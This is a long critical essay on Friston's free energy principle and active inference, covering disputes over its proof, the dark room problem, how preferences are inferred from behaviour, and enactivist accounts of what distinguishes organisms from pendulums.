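Friston's early papers on the idea, from about 2005 to 2010, were mainly about the brain. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) describes the argument at that stage as intuitive: any recognisable system has to keep its entropy low against disturbances that would disperse it, and minimising F is a way of doing so.

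*Life as we know it* extended the argument to living systems in general and offered what Friston called a heuristic proof that biological self-organisation is "inevitable" in any ergodic system with a Markov blanket. To illustrate this, he simulated a "primordial soup" of moving particles that have internal chemical states and affect one another only at short range. He wanted to find something in this arbitrary example with four attributes of living systems: ergodicity, a Markov blanket, apparent inference about the outside, and apparent maintenance of its own structure.

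Friston and colleagues describe a later simulation of the same kind. They identified a blanket around a cluster of simulated molecules, then looked for the combinations of internal and external states that were most strongly correlated. The chemical states inside tracked the movement of molecules outside, which they interpret as inference. But a search for the strongest correlations is likely to find some. Even a real correlation shows only that the inside and the outside are synchronised, not that the cluster is doing anything to hold itself together.

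Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extended the principle again, to every "thing" that has a blanket. It presented the result as a kind of mechanics with the same foundations as classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. He and his co-authors later acknowledged that the monograph had not been externally peer reviewed and contained at least one technical error. A principle this broad also covers thermometers and perhaps pendulums, so it may not explain what is special about organisms.

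### What "must" means here

Friston reports that the earlier argument for the principle was that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist", so biological systems must minimise it. He found this somewhat tautological and reversed it to say that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy".

The 2013 version differs from the earlier argument in its use of the word "appear" and in what Friston takes as given. The earlier argument sounds like a warning about what will happen to systems that fail to minimise F. In the 2013 version, he assumes a system that already persists and proves something about how we can describe it. Reversing the statement makes no logical difference, because "whatever doesn't minimise F doesn't exist" and "whatever exists minimises F" are equivalent.

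Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, who both work within the theory, write in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025) that "conceptually this is a tautology." On their account, if a system is on an attractor (a set of states it keeps returning to), then it looks as if it is minimising variational free energy. They add that the direction of this statement is crucial, because one assumes at the outset that the system is a thing.

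The "must" in the free energy principle is a logical requirement, like the rule that the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180 degrees, and does not imply that a system works to meet it. A bacterium that swims into acid and dies has not broken the principle, because the principle applies only to systems that persist. Since the principle assumes persistence, it cannot explain why the bacterium persisted as long as it did. That explanation still has to come from chemistry and natural selection.

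Some writers, including McCulloch (2025) in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, still hold the stronger view that any system with a blanket must act to minimise F, and that systems that fail to do so dissolve into their surroundings. McCulloch built a neural network meant to implement the principle, and reports that after losing 75 per cent of its structure it recovered to within 4.7 times its original error. This is evidence that the network is robust, but it can't show that every persisting system minimises F, because the network minimises a training error that he chose and then interpreted as an approximation to F.

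### Errors in the proof

Even the weaker, descriptive claim needs a sound proof. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by someone who studied with Friston, describes the realisation that the principle was a physicist's intuition that "did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings". *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), an introductory tutorial, has an appendix on unresolved debates about the formalism and how generally it applies.

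The most detailed examination of the 2013 proof is by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found that Friston's papers define a Markov blanket in two ways. Under the 2013 definition, the inside and the outside do not act directly on each other. Later papers use the statistical definition, under which the inside and the outside are independent once we know the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems with four variables to show that a system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

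A system could satisfy only the definition about influence. For example, what happened at a bacterium's membrane a second ago has left traces both in its internal chemistry and in the water outside. These traces can remain correlated even if we know everything about the membrane's current state.

Their other main objection is to the central lemma of the 2013 paper, where Friston claims that some q, which depends only on the internal states, makes the motion of the internal and active states a descent on F. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples in which no such q exists. Where one does exist, Friston infers that the gap D must be zero because it has no slope. But having no slope only makes D constant. They construct systems in which that constant is as large as one likes, so the "beliefs" inside can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution.

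Friston and colleagues replied that all the observations were interesting, some were correct, and none "confound" the principle. They accepted that a system can meet one definition without meeting the other, and said that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, which the early papers failed to make explicit. They also accepted that the gap can be large, but argued that this does not matter. If D is the same everywhere, F and surprisal have the same slopes, so a system that descends one also descends the other. This is a good reply for cases where D is constant, but they added that nothing guarantees that it is.

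They also restate the principle. They now say that we can always read self-organisation to a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", rather than that it minimises F. The inference appears only on average, because the internal state that encodes q is the expected one given the state of the blanket, not the system's actual one. For a bacterium, q would depend on the average internal chemistry of many bacteria whose membranes are in the same state.

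Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal and do not claim to have refuted it. But because the state of the blanket determines the average internal state, they doubt that the inside, rather than the blanket itself, encodes anything. I think this doubt is reasonable, and it matters especially for self-preservation because a bacterium swims according to its actual internal chemistry, not the average.

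### How many systems qualify

Aguilera and colleagues worked out how many systems the repaired principle covers. They considered about the simplest systems that could qualify, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, with separate external, sensory, active and internal parts.

Two of the requirements, that the statistical blanket exists and that there is no solenoidal flow between the different parts, hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". Solenoidal flow between parts would add terms that disrupt the connection with F. To rule it out in the weakly coupled systems studied, connected parts must influence each other equally strongly. This is rarely true of organisms. For example, light changes the state of the eye but is almost unaffected by it.

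Another problem, which affects even the systems that qualify, is that the derivation treats the rate at which an average state changes as if it were the average of the rates of change. These differ because the average of the rates leaves out the system's history. In systems with the required symmetry, the free energy description implies, to first order, that the most likely external state stays still even though it is actually moving. Aguilera and colleagues also ran simulations in which the predicted state drifted off at random, even with very little noise, while the real one did not. In the weakly coupled case, they found that the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

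The weaker claim that systems minimise F only on average is much less informative. Aguilera and colleagues compare it with saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average. Even if true, this tells us little about what any one organism will do next, which depends on its own history.

They did not test nonlinear systems, which include most living things. They expect those to do worse, because stronger and more complicated interactions make it harder to separate the inside from the outside. That is plausible, but they have not proved it.

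In their reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accuse Aguilera and colleagues of misinterpreting surprisal and F, especially their slopes and minima, but credit the critique with improving everyone's understanding of the principle's scope. Sakthivadivel (2022) concedes more in a separate reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*. He calls the critique's derivations "largely correct" on the two points he discusses, and agrees that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power.

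### Paths instead of states

Friston and colleagues set out such a version. They assign probabilities to whole trajectories through time, and the surprisal of a trajectory measures how far random disturbances have pushed the system off its most likely course. They no longer assume that a steady state exists, but they do assume that the rules governing the motion stay the same over the period studied, which they take to be fairly short. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also notes that the path-based approach does not assume a steady state.

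This version seems to deal with the problem of traces from the past. The blanket now has to separate the inside from the outside given its whole history, which for the membrane includes what happened a second ago. This version also suits organisms better in one respect, since they grow and age and so are never strictly in a steady state.

The path-based version is also restricted. Its derivation applies most directly to "conservative" particles, which are large enough for random disturbances to be negligible, because only these always follow their most likely path. A bacterium may not qualify, since water molecules knock it off course within seconds.

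The later version has a bigger problem as an account of self-preservation. In the earlier version, the steady state connected low surprisal with staying the same, whereas a path can lead anywhere. The most likely path of a human being over 120 years ends in death, and a patient who dies at 85 has hardly departed from it. Friston and colleagues avoid this result by considering only short periods. But the principle then describes a system staying on its usual course, and whether that course keeps it in existence depends on the system.

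### Could anything refute it?

By 2025 the disagreement was as much about interpretation as about mathematics. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that we can treat the brain as performing inference only by idealising it, much as physicists treat a cow as a sphere. Friston partly agrees in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, saying that "as if" in his papers marks a mathematical equivalence that "lends itself to multiple interpretations", but he denies that the description has to be inaccurate. Astronomers can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, though landing there requires knowing about its craters. Similarly, he thinks inference exactly describes the activity of large groups of neurons, though not of each neuron.

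If the principle is a conditional with a mathematical proof, no experiment can refute it. If biologists found that a bacterium's inside and outside remained correlated given the entire history of its membrane, they would have shown that the bacterium has no Markov blanket there. The principle then wouldn't apply to it, but the conditional would still be true. A mathematician could refute a particular version with a counterexample, as Biehl and colleagues did with the lemma of 2013. Friston responded by stating the conditions more carefully, which is normal practice in mathematics, but each added condition leaves fewer systems that the principle definitely covers.

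Experiments can refute more specific theories. Friston notes, for example, that three further approximations turn the principle into predictive coding, the theory that brain circuits pass on the differences between their predictions and the input they receive. Predictive coding could be wrong about the brain even if the principle is sound. Other researchers have proposed that neurons, bacteria and even plants perform inference by minimising F. Aguilera and colleagues point out that these proposals draw much of their support from the principle. If the principle is only a way of describing whatever persists, it can't provide that support, and the claim that a bacterium stays alive by minimising F needs evidence from bacteria.

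## How active inference turns expected states into preferences

The bacterium in the earlier example swam until its receptor filled because a full receptor was the more probable observation for bacteria of its kind. Active inference generalises this by using expectations where other theories use goals. We would normally say that a cold lizard crawls onto a sunny rock because it wants to be warm and can tell that the rock is warm. On the active inference account, the lizard expects to be warm, senses that it is cold, and moves until what it senses matches its expectation.

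*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes humans as born expecting a body temperature around 37 °C, and levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose within certain ranges. If these expectations changed with evidence, as ordinary ones do, a person with a week-long fever would come to expect 39 °C, and her body would stop trying to cool down. The paper therefore gives the innate expectations infinite precision, so that no experience can update them.

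*Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* (Bruineberg, 2017) gives the example of someone standing under a shower that is much too hot. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the shower is too hot, and a good scientist would accept it and stop there. For the person to turn the tap, her brain has to treat being burned as extremely improbable, even while it is happening. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who is invested in the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world until the evidence agrees.

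So "expect" has two meanings here. The person expects to be burned in the sense that she predicts it will happen if she does nothing. She also expects to be comfortable in the sense that she acts to make it so. The mathematics of planning represents these with separate probability distributions.

### Risk and ambiguity

An animal that plans has to compare outcomes that have not happened yet. In active inference it does this with expected free energy, G, which gives a score to each policy, or possible course of action. The lower the score, the better the policy. If π is a policy, o an outcome that the animal might observe and s a hidden state of the world, then

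G(π) = D(Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)) + the average, over Q(s|π), of H[P(o|s)].

The first term is risk. Q(o|π) is the probability the animal predicts for each outcome if it follows the policy. P(o) represents its prior preferences, the probability each outcome would have if everything went as the animal "expects" in the second sense. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so risk measures how far the predicted outcomes differ from the preferred ones.

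The second term, ambiguity, uses the entropy H to measure how uncertain the animal would still be about its observations if it knew the hidden state. If a heat receptor is equally likely to fire or not whatever the temperature, the ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the receptor always responds correctly, the ambiguity is zero. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, because what one sees then depends on what is there.

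*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* points out that variational free energy (F) is a bound on surprisal, but expected free energy (G) is not. The argument that a system keeps its surprisal low by lowering F therefore doesn't extend to lowering G in planning. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* justifies G differently, by starting from agents that work towards a target distribution of preferred states, so the preferences are an input to the derivation.

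### Choosing between warm and cold

Suppose an animal's preferred distribution is 0.95 warm and 0.05 cold. If it stays where it is, it has a 0.4 chance of being warm. If it moves to a sheltered spot, the chance is 0.9. It senses temperature equally well in both places, so the ambiguity is the same and only the risk matters:

- staying: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) ≈ 1.14 nats
- moving: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.02 nats

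Moving has the lower risk, so the animal moves. Now suppose that another animal has the opposite preferences but makes the same predictions.

| Preferred distribution | Risk of staying | Risk of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 warm, 0.05 cold | 1.14 | 0.02 | move |
| 0.05 warm, 0.95 cold | 0.56 | 2.38 | stay |

The second animal stays in the cold, even if the cold will kill it. Both animals minimise expected free energy correctly, so minimising it favours survival only if the animal's preferences already do. A modeller can also leave the preferences out. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preferences about some variable as preferring whatever it predicts will happen, so its risk for that variable is zero no matter what it does.

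(In the standard model the choice is not quite automatic. The probability of a policy is proportional to e to the power −G, so the first animal moves about three times in four. A further parameter can make the choice as decisive as the modeller likes.)

The formula has another consequence that is odd if P describes what the animal wants. A third spot where warmth was certain would have a risk of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, compared with 0.02 for a nine-in-ten chance of warmth. An animal that minimised risk would choose the nine-in-ten chance over certain warmth, because D is larger when cold is impossible than when cold is twice as likely as the animal expects. This makes sense if P describes how often animals of its kind are warm. A modeller can remove the oddity by raising the preferred probability of warmth to 0.999, but then P no longer describes what usually happens.

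### Acting before anything goes wrong

Both risks concern the future, so the first animal might still be warm when it leaves. It moves because the sun is about to set. Physiologists call regulation in advance of need allostasis, as opposed to homeostasis in the narrow sense, in which the body corrects a deviation that has already occurred.

An organism needs to regulate in advance because some errors would do too much harm before it could correct them. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, gives the example of an approaching lion, where an answer "in the long run is no good". He quotes the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, who called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and suggested that control in advance evolves to overcome its limits. Klein presents this as a problem for theories in which the brain passes on only prediction errors. It is less of a problem for models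 that use expected free energy, because in these the brain compares policies before any error has occurred, though it would still have to do so fast enough.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use the free energy principle to separate several ways of coping with an uncertain environment. They propose that cognition requires an agent to detach itself from the present and consider situations that are not actual, as the patient does when she thinks about what she would do with an extra year. A bacterium that only responds to the sugar around it does not meet this requirement. They don't think flexible behaviour is enough for cognition either, even when it anticipates a need.

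The difference affects what the agent can prefer. In the worked example, the animal prefers warmth, which it needs to survive, but its model doesn't represent being alive or dead. It would accept warmth from a source that was slowly poisoning it. To prefer survival itself, an agent would need a model that distinguishes futures in which it exists from futures in which it doesn't.

### Do we just not meet the animals that prefer the cold?

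Friston replies that systems with the wrong preferences do not last, so we should not expect to find them. He makes this argument in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), a written conversation in which Thornton, Friston and Clark speak as an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. He says that agents that seek out dark, unchanging rooms "can only exist if they can exist". He calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to one in natural selection: I am here because I am fit, and I am fit because I am here. Some cave animals do live in the dark, and their expectations suit them to it.

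This filter can be strong. Suppose a night in the cold is fatal, and we start with 500 animals that prefer warmth and 500 that prefer cold, all of which take the policy with the lower risk. Those that prefer warmth have a 0.9 chance of surviving each night, and those that prefer cold have a 0.4 chance. After five nights, about 295 of the first kind and 5 of the second remain. Almost all the survivors prefer warmth, although no animal has changed its preferences.

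This explains why most of the survivors prefer warmth, but not why any particular animal does. To explain that, we would have to look at the animal's genes and development. Similarly, if an orchestra hires only people who can read music, its policy explains why all its members can, but to explain how the oboist learned, we would have to look at her childhood.

Friston and others do refer to these causes. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) describes some prior beliefs, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration, as innate products of natural selection, and others as learned. Because offspring inherit preferences, selection can do more than filter out the unfit. It may also explain how a preference became common and well adjusted. But then natural selection is the explanation, and the distribution P records its result. Hohwy, in *Conscious self-evidencing*,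 says instead that self-evidencing is not an evolved function and follows from what it is for a self-organising system to exist. On that view only the filtering remains, and filtering cannot explain an individual's preferences.

The filter is also backward-looking. If the patient is 70, her survival shows that her preferences have not killed her so far. That doesn't rule out her preferring to refuse treatment now, since she has never faced this choice before.

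### The dark room problem

A well-known objection to theories of this kind is that if animals minimised surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen to them.

In the 2012 conversation, Thornton presents this as a dilemma. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to what it senses. If a theorist may choose any probabilities, she can make any behaviour count as reducing surprise, and the principle becomes true by definition. If she uses only the frequencies of raw sensations, the principle has content, but it implies that animals should go to the least stimulating place they can find.

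Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room minimises how much the agent's sensations vary, but not their average surprise under that model. Suppose a person's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. In a permanently dark room her sensations never vary, but her surprisal at each moment is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Outside, where it is light 90% of the time, her average surprisal is 0.33 nats.

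This answers the objection about darkness, but a permanently lit room would have even lower surprisal, at 0.11. She would leave that room too only if her model expected change. Friston says that an agent's model must include wandering through many sensory states, because the agent's ancestors lived in a changing world. So the answer works if the model already expects a varied life.

Thornton then imagines four robots that film a football match. All four reduce surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the image, one crashes into a barrier while trying to see the patch's edges better, one does nothing, one wanders off and stares at a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark replies that selection would limit the choice of probabilities, because only robots that behaved in certain ways would survive. But he adds that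 somebody must first specify the robots' job and how long they have to do it. Friston thinks the principle specifies the job, which is to keep free energy low over time. But Clark points out that different kinds of animal in a wood can do that job while living in very different ways.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone renewed the objection, directing it at predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, which counts against the obvious reply that someone there would get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone quote Klein, who says his mind could easily predict what would happen to him there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

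They accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it does not linger in such rooms. But they worry that such self-predictions are either false or trivially true. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, then no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement", used this way, explained nothing.

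In one of two published replies, *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that an agent's predictions have to be optimistic. During a famine, for example, the body goes on predicting adequate glucose, and this keeps the animal foraging. How much a prediction influences action depends on its precision, the confidence attached to it. A hunger striker temporarily gives more precision to her political expectations than to her bodily ones. This addition is useful because it lets the theory describe people who knowingly act against their own survival.

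Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that their account is highly testable, because once we specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. That seems right for a fully specified model. However, they base the initial expectations on the conditions in which the organism remains viable, so the modeller has built in the tendency to survive from the start.

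Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent has to minimise error over the long term. G can also be written with a term that rewards gaining information, and an agent that minimises G in this form will explore now to predict better later. This explains why a newcomer would leave the room, but gives less reason to stay out once the agent has learned what it can. Sun and Firestone answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that nobody has said how long the long term is, and that people replay favourite songs from which they learn nothing. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, even though she will have very little time to benefit from better predictions.

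Against the appeal to optimism, they imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily variable where it should be. Most people would still want to leave. If we say that these people optimistically predict friends and walks in the hills, we have to know what they want before we can tell which predictions are optimistic. Many predictions are also pessimistic. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her, but if the prediction were self-fulfilling, it should make her drink more.

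The formula for G offers a solution to this last problem. Her prediction that she will drink too much belongs to Q, and the sober evening she tries to bring about belongs to P, so she can predict one and prefer the other. But this weakens the claim by Van de Cruys and colleagues that beliefs and desires do not essentially differ. They could reply that Q and P are both probability distributions, and that precision determines which of them gives way. Even so, they need P to play the role of a desire, and they have to find out what it contains the same way anyone finds out what people want.

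### Does behaviour show what an agent really wants?

It may seem that we could settle what an agent wants by watching it for long enough. Decision theory gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose an agent has a prior probability p(h) for each hidden state h, and a loss L(h, a) that measures how bad it would be to take action a in that state. After observing o, a Bayesian agent takes the action that minimises

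Σ p(h) p(o|h) L(h, a).

The prior and the loss appear only as a product, so doubling the odds of one state and halving every loss in it leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

Suppose three animals hear a rustle in the grass, and each must either flee or stay. Each loses something if it stays when a predator is there, and loses 1 unit if it flees when there is no predator. It loses nothing in the other two cases.

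| Animal | Prior odds that a predator is near | Loss from being caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 to 10 | 100 |
| C | 10 to 1 | 1 |

In each case the odds multiplied by the loss come to 10, so all three flee whenever the sound is more than a tenth as likely with a predator nearby as without one. We might say A is desperate to survive. C minds being caught no more than it minds a wasted run, but it thinks predators are almost everywhere. Nobody could tell the three apart by watching them respond to sounds.

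A related group of results, the complete class theorems, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose we fix the losses and consider a rule for choosing actions, where no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under certain technical conditions, this rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are. So an observer who has assumed some losses can usually find beliefs that make sensible behaviour optimal.

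This flexibility lets active inference replace goals with expectations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* notes that we can recast any scheme that optimises some objective as minimising surprise, if we make the optimal values the agent's preferences. We could do the same for an agent that was trying to die, so the fact that we can describe an agent this way is no evidence that it wants to survive. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) says only that systems will "look as if" they minimise risk and ambiguity.

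There may still be a fact about what an agent wants. One way to tell beliefs from preferences is to see which change with evidence. If we kept the three animals where there were no predators, C should gradually come to think predators are rare and stop fleeing at faint sounds. A would still flee at sounds that C now ignored, because A's loss from being caught is so much larger. By this test, an expectation of 37 °C that no experience can update counts as a preference.

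The test assumes that an animal's beliefs respond to evidence and its preferences do not, which is only roughly true of people. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, finds out that she isn't, and gives up the ambition along with the belief. Still, the patient can tell us separately how likely she thinks the extra year is and how much she wants it. A bacterium can't report such things, and its behaviour towards sugar fits many combinations of belief and preference, if it has either. Anyone who says that it really wants to survive needs evidence about how it works inside.

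## What separates an organism from a pendulum

A pendulum pushed to one side swings for a while and then hangs straight down again, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The free energy principle seems to describe both the pendulum's return and a feverish body's return to 37 °C as movement towards more probable states. A description that fits both can't explain why living things strive to survive and pendulums don't.

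Suppose a one-kilogram weight hangs from a one-metre string in a room at 20 °C, and only air molecules disturb it. The probability of a position is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed to lift the weight there, so the surprisal of that position is E/kT higher than that of hanging straight. A tilt of one degree takes about 0.0015 joules. Dividing this by kT, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, gives nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ nats. On this measure, the harmless tilt is far more surprising than the fever of 38.5 °C in the earlier example, which had a surprisal only 12.5 nats above that of normal body temperature.

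A pebble hardly moves, and it can keep its shape for centuries without doing anything to maintain it. Friston recognised in 2013 that low entropy alone does not distinguish a living system from a petrified stone, as Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) point out in *Laying down a forking path*.

### Survival as stability

In the doctoral philosophy thesis *Every body’s gotta eat*, Nave (2022) finds the same idea of survival in the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). For Ashby, a system survives if certain essential variables, such as its temperature, stay stable when something disturbs it. He wrote in 1962 that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". He treated a hanging pendulum and a cube lying on one face as trivial cases, and thought that interesting cases differ from them only in scale.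 One of his own machines, the homeostat, responded to a disturbance by flailing at random until it was stable again.

Ashby wanted to rid science of talk about purposes, so it didn't trouble him that his account covered pendulums. Nave objects to later theorists who share his account of survival but call the stable states "goals" that a system is "trying" to reach. She argues that, on those terms, either every system with stable states has goals, including pendulums, or no system does and talk of goals is just a convenient way of speaking. She calls the first view "mathematically-motivated animism".

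Her main example is more complicated than a pendulum. The control centre of Britain's electricity grid, near Reading, keeps the voltage in the power lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it can order a hydroelectric station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. It also uses AI to forecast demand and bad weather, so it can act before the voltage changes. The centre itself depends on keeping the grid running, because in a long blackout its backup generators would run out of fuel and it would stop working.

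A defender of the free energy principle might exclude the hanging pendulum because it rests at thermodynamic equilibrium, as no living organism does. This would not exclude the control centre, which runs on a constant supply of power. But Nave doesn't think the control centre strives to survive either. Its transistors and copper wires stay intact when the current stops, and it can carry on as before when the current returns. The control centre therefore depends on its activity only to keep operating, whereas a cell depends on its activity to exist, because its parts decay and only that activity replaces them.

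Nave extends the criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). On Nave's reading, the principle's central move is to replace the drive for self-preservation with the single requirement that a living system keep showing its most likely pattern of activity over time.

### What defenders of the principle can reply

Friston could reply that the free energy principle doesn't imply that a pendulum makes an effort. He uses "model" to mean only a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, and when he says that a brain behaves "as if" it were interpreting its input under such a model, he is referring to the mathematical equivalence described earlier.

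This reply removes the absurdity about pendulums but raises another problem. Friston says that the equivalence lets us interpret any brain in terms of purposes, at a suitable scale. If the same equivalence holds for a pendulum, it allows the same interpretation there. We then need a further reason to accept the interpretation for the brain and reject it for the pendulum, and that reason, rather than the principle, would explain the difference between them.

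Nave also doubts that all talk of goals could be just a convenient way of speaking. If a machine's goals exist only relative to people's interests, then people must have interests that do not depend on someone else's description. This seems right, but Friston could agree that human goals are real and say that something other than the free energy principle accounts for them. He would then no longer be using the principle to explain why we strive.

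Other defenders draw the line within the class of systems that the principle covers. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) distinguishes merely reactive behaviour from "sentient" behaviour, in which an agent models the consequences of its actions (the term implies nothing about feelings), and from intentional behaviour, which is driven by a preferred endpoint. A pendulum has no internal state that represents what would happen if it swung the other way, so its behaviour is reactive at most. The distinction is sensible, but drawing it means conceding that minimising variational free energy isn't enough to give a system purposes.

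We could also grade goal-directedness by how far into the future a system's model extends. A cooling cup of tea would have the most basic kind, because its rate of cooling depends only on how much warmer it is than the room now. Someone who adds cold milk because she expects that the tea would otherwise burn her tongue would have a more advanced kind. Natural selection would have the same basic kind as the tea, since it adapts organisms to their surroundings without representing the future.

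But grading systems by how far ahead they look makes the control centre, which forecasts tomorrow's wind, more purposive than a bacterium, which as far as anyone knows forecasts nothing. That may be right for some senses of "purposive", but we would expect the opposite if the question is which of them strives to survive. We also can't infer what a forecast is for from its length, since an animal that prefers temperatures cold enough to kill it could plan its nights years in advance.

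Nave accepts that prediction helps organisms foresee and avoid threats. But she thinks that "control is the means, not the goal", and that we have to look elsewhere for the goal.

### Systems that make themselves

Nave looks for the difference in enactivism, a tradition in which philosophers and scientists trace the mind to the way living bodies act and maintain themselves. Much of it grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", in the 1970s.

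An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components which, by interacting, keep regenerating the network and also make the system a distinct unit in space. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough for the reactions to continue.

Di Paolo and colleagues contrast this with a crystal that forms in a supersaturated solution. The crystal organises itself and stays intact, but it doesn't go on producing the processes that formed it. They object that Friston and others, who claim to have derived autopoiesis from the free energy principle, have derived only the kind of persistence a crystal has. Friston assumes a Markov blanket in his mathematics, and nothing inside the system has to build it.

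The philosopher Hans Jonas explained why self-making might matter to the thing that does it. A pebble stays the same pebble by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism constantly replaces its matter and would die if it stopped. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because the organism is free of any particular piece of matter but always needs a new supply. His account adds to the earlier comparison with petrol, because a car with an empty tank still exists, whereas an organism needs food to keep existing.

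Autopoiesis alone gives us no way to distinguish better conditions from worse ones. A network either regenerates itself or it doesn't, and a bacterium that will starve in an hour is still regenerating itself. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added the requirement of "adaptivity", which means that the system must be able to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings to turn away from courses that would end in its death. For instance, when a patient loses blood, her vessels narrow and her heart beats faster before her organs fail.

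Later enactivists generalised Maturana and Varela's idea from chemical networks to any network in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to sustain at least one other. They call this "operational closure". Food, heat and even viruses can still enter an operationally closed system. These enactivists also require the network to be precarious, meaning that each process would run down without support from the others.

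Nave thinks this definition is still too general, because it covers only processes, not the structures that direct them. In the Earth's water cycle, for example, evaporation forms clouds, clouds produce rain, and rain refills the lakes and seas from which water evaporates. If one of these processes stopped, the others would run down, but the rock that holds the seas wouldn't fall apart.

### Closure of constraints

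Nave prefers an account that Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio set out in 2015, after Mossio had developed similar ideas with Alvaro Moreno. It distinguishes processes from constraints. A constraint affects a process but stays unchanged while the process lasts. A water pipe, for example, constrains the flow of water because it directs the water without being used up.

An enzyme is the standard biological example of a constraint. It makes a chemical reaction run much faster and is unchanged by it, so it is a constraint over the fraction of a second that the reaction takes. Over hours or days, the enzyme gets damaged or broken down, and the cell has to make another through a process that has its own constraints. A system has closure of constraints if it contains a set of constraints in which each member depends on at least one other for its production or repair, and at least one other depends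 on it.

We can trace one such loop through a cell's protein-making machinery:

1. Enzymes called synthetases attach amino acids to small carrier molecules.
2. The carriers take the amino acids to the ribosomes, large molecular machines that join them into proteins.
3. Among the proteins that the ribosomes make are new synthetases, along with the proteins that form part of new ribosomes.

If all the synthetases or all the ribosomes vanished, the cell could make no proteins, and whichever remained would eventually wear out with nothing to replace it. Closure applies only to these constraints, since energy and raw materials still come from outside.

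The biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that released energy does useful work only if something directs it, as a cylinder directs expanding gas against a piston, and that building such a thing usually takes work. A cell's work is part of the loop because it rebuilds the structures that direct the cell's energy, whereas an engine's cylinder is made in a factory. The control centre is like the engine, because nothing it does with electricity makes new transistors.

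### The flame and the bacterium

Mark Bickhard, who works on the philosophy of mind and psychology, makes a distinction close to Di Paolo's by comparing a candle flame with a bacterium. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax so that it can burn, and the rising hot gas carries away waste and draws in fresh oxygen. The flame thus sustains the conditions for its own burning. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bickhard calls this only "simple" self-maintenance because the flame can't change what it does to find better conditions, such as by moving to another candle when the wax runs low.

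A bacterium, by contrast, switches between activities depending on its circumstances, which Bickhard calls "recursive" self-maintenance. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often when the sugar is increasing, so it travels further in good directions than in bad ones.

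The cell detects the increase by comparing the present with the recent past. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein. The altered protein drifts to the motors that turn the cell's tails and makes the motors reverse, so the cell tumbles. When sugar binds to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active, and the cell tumbles less.

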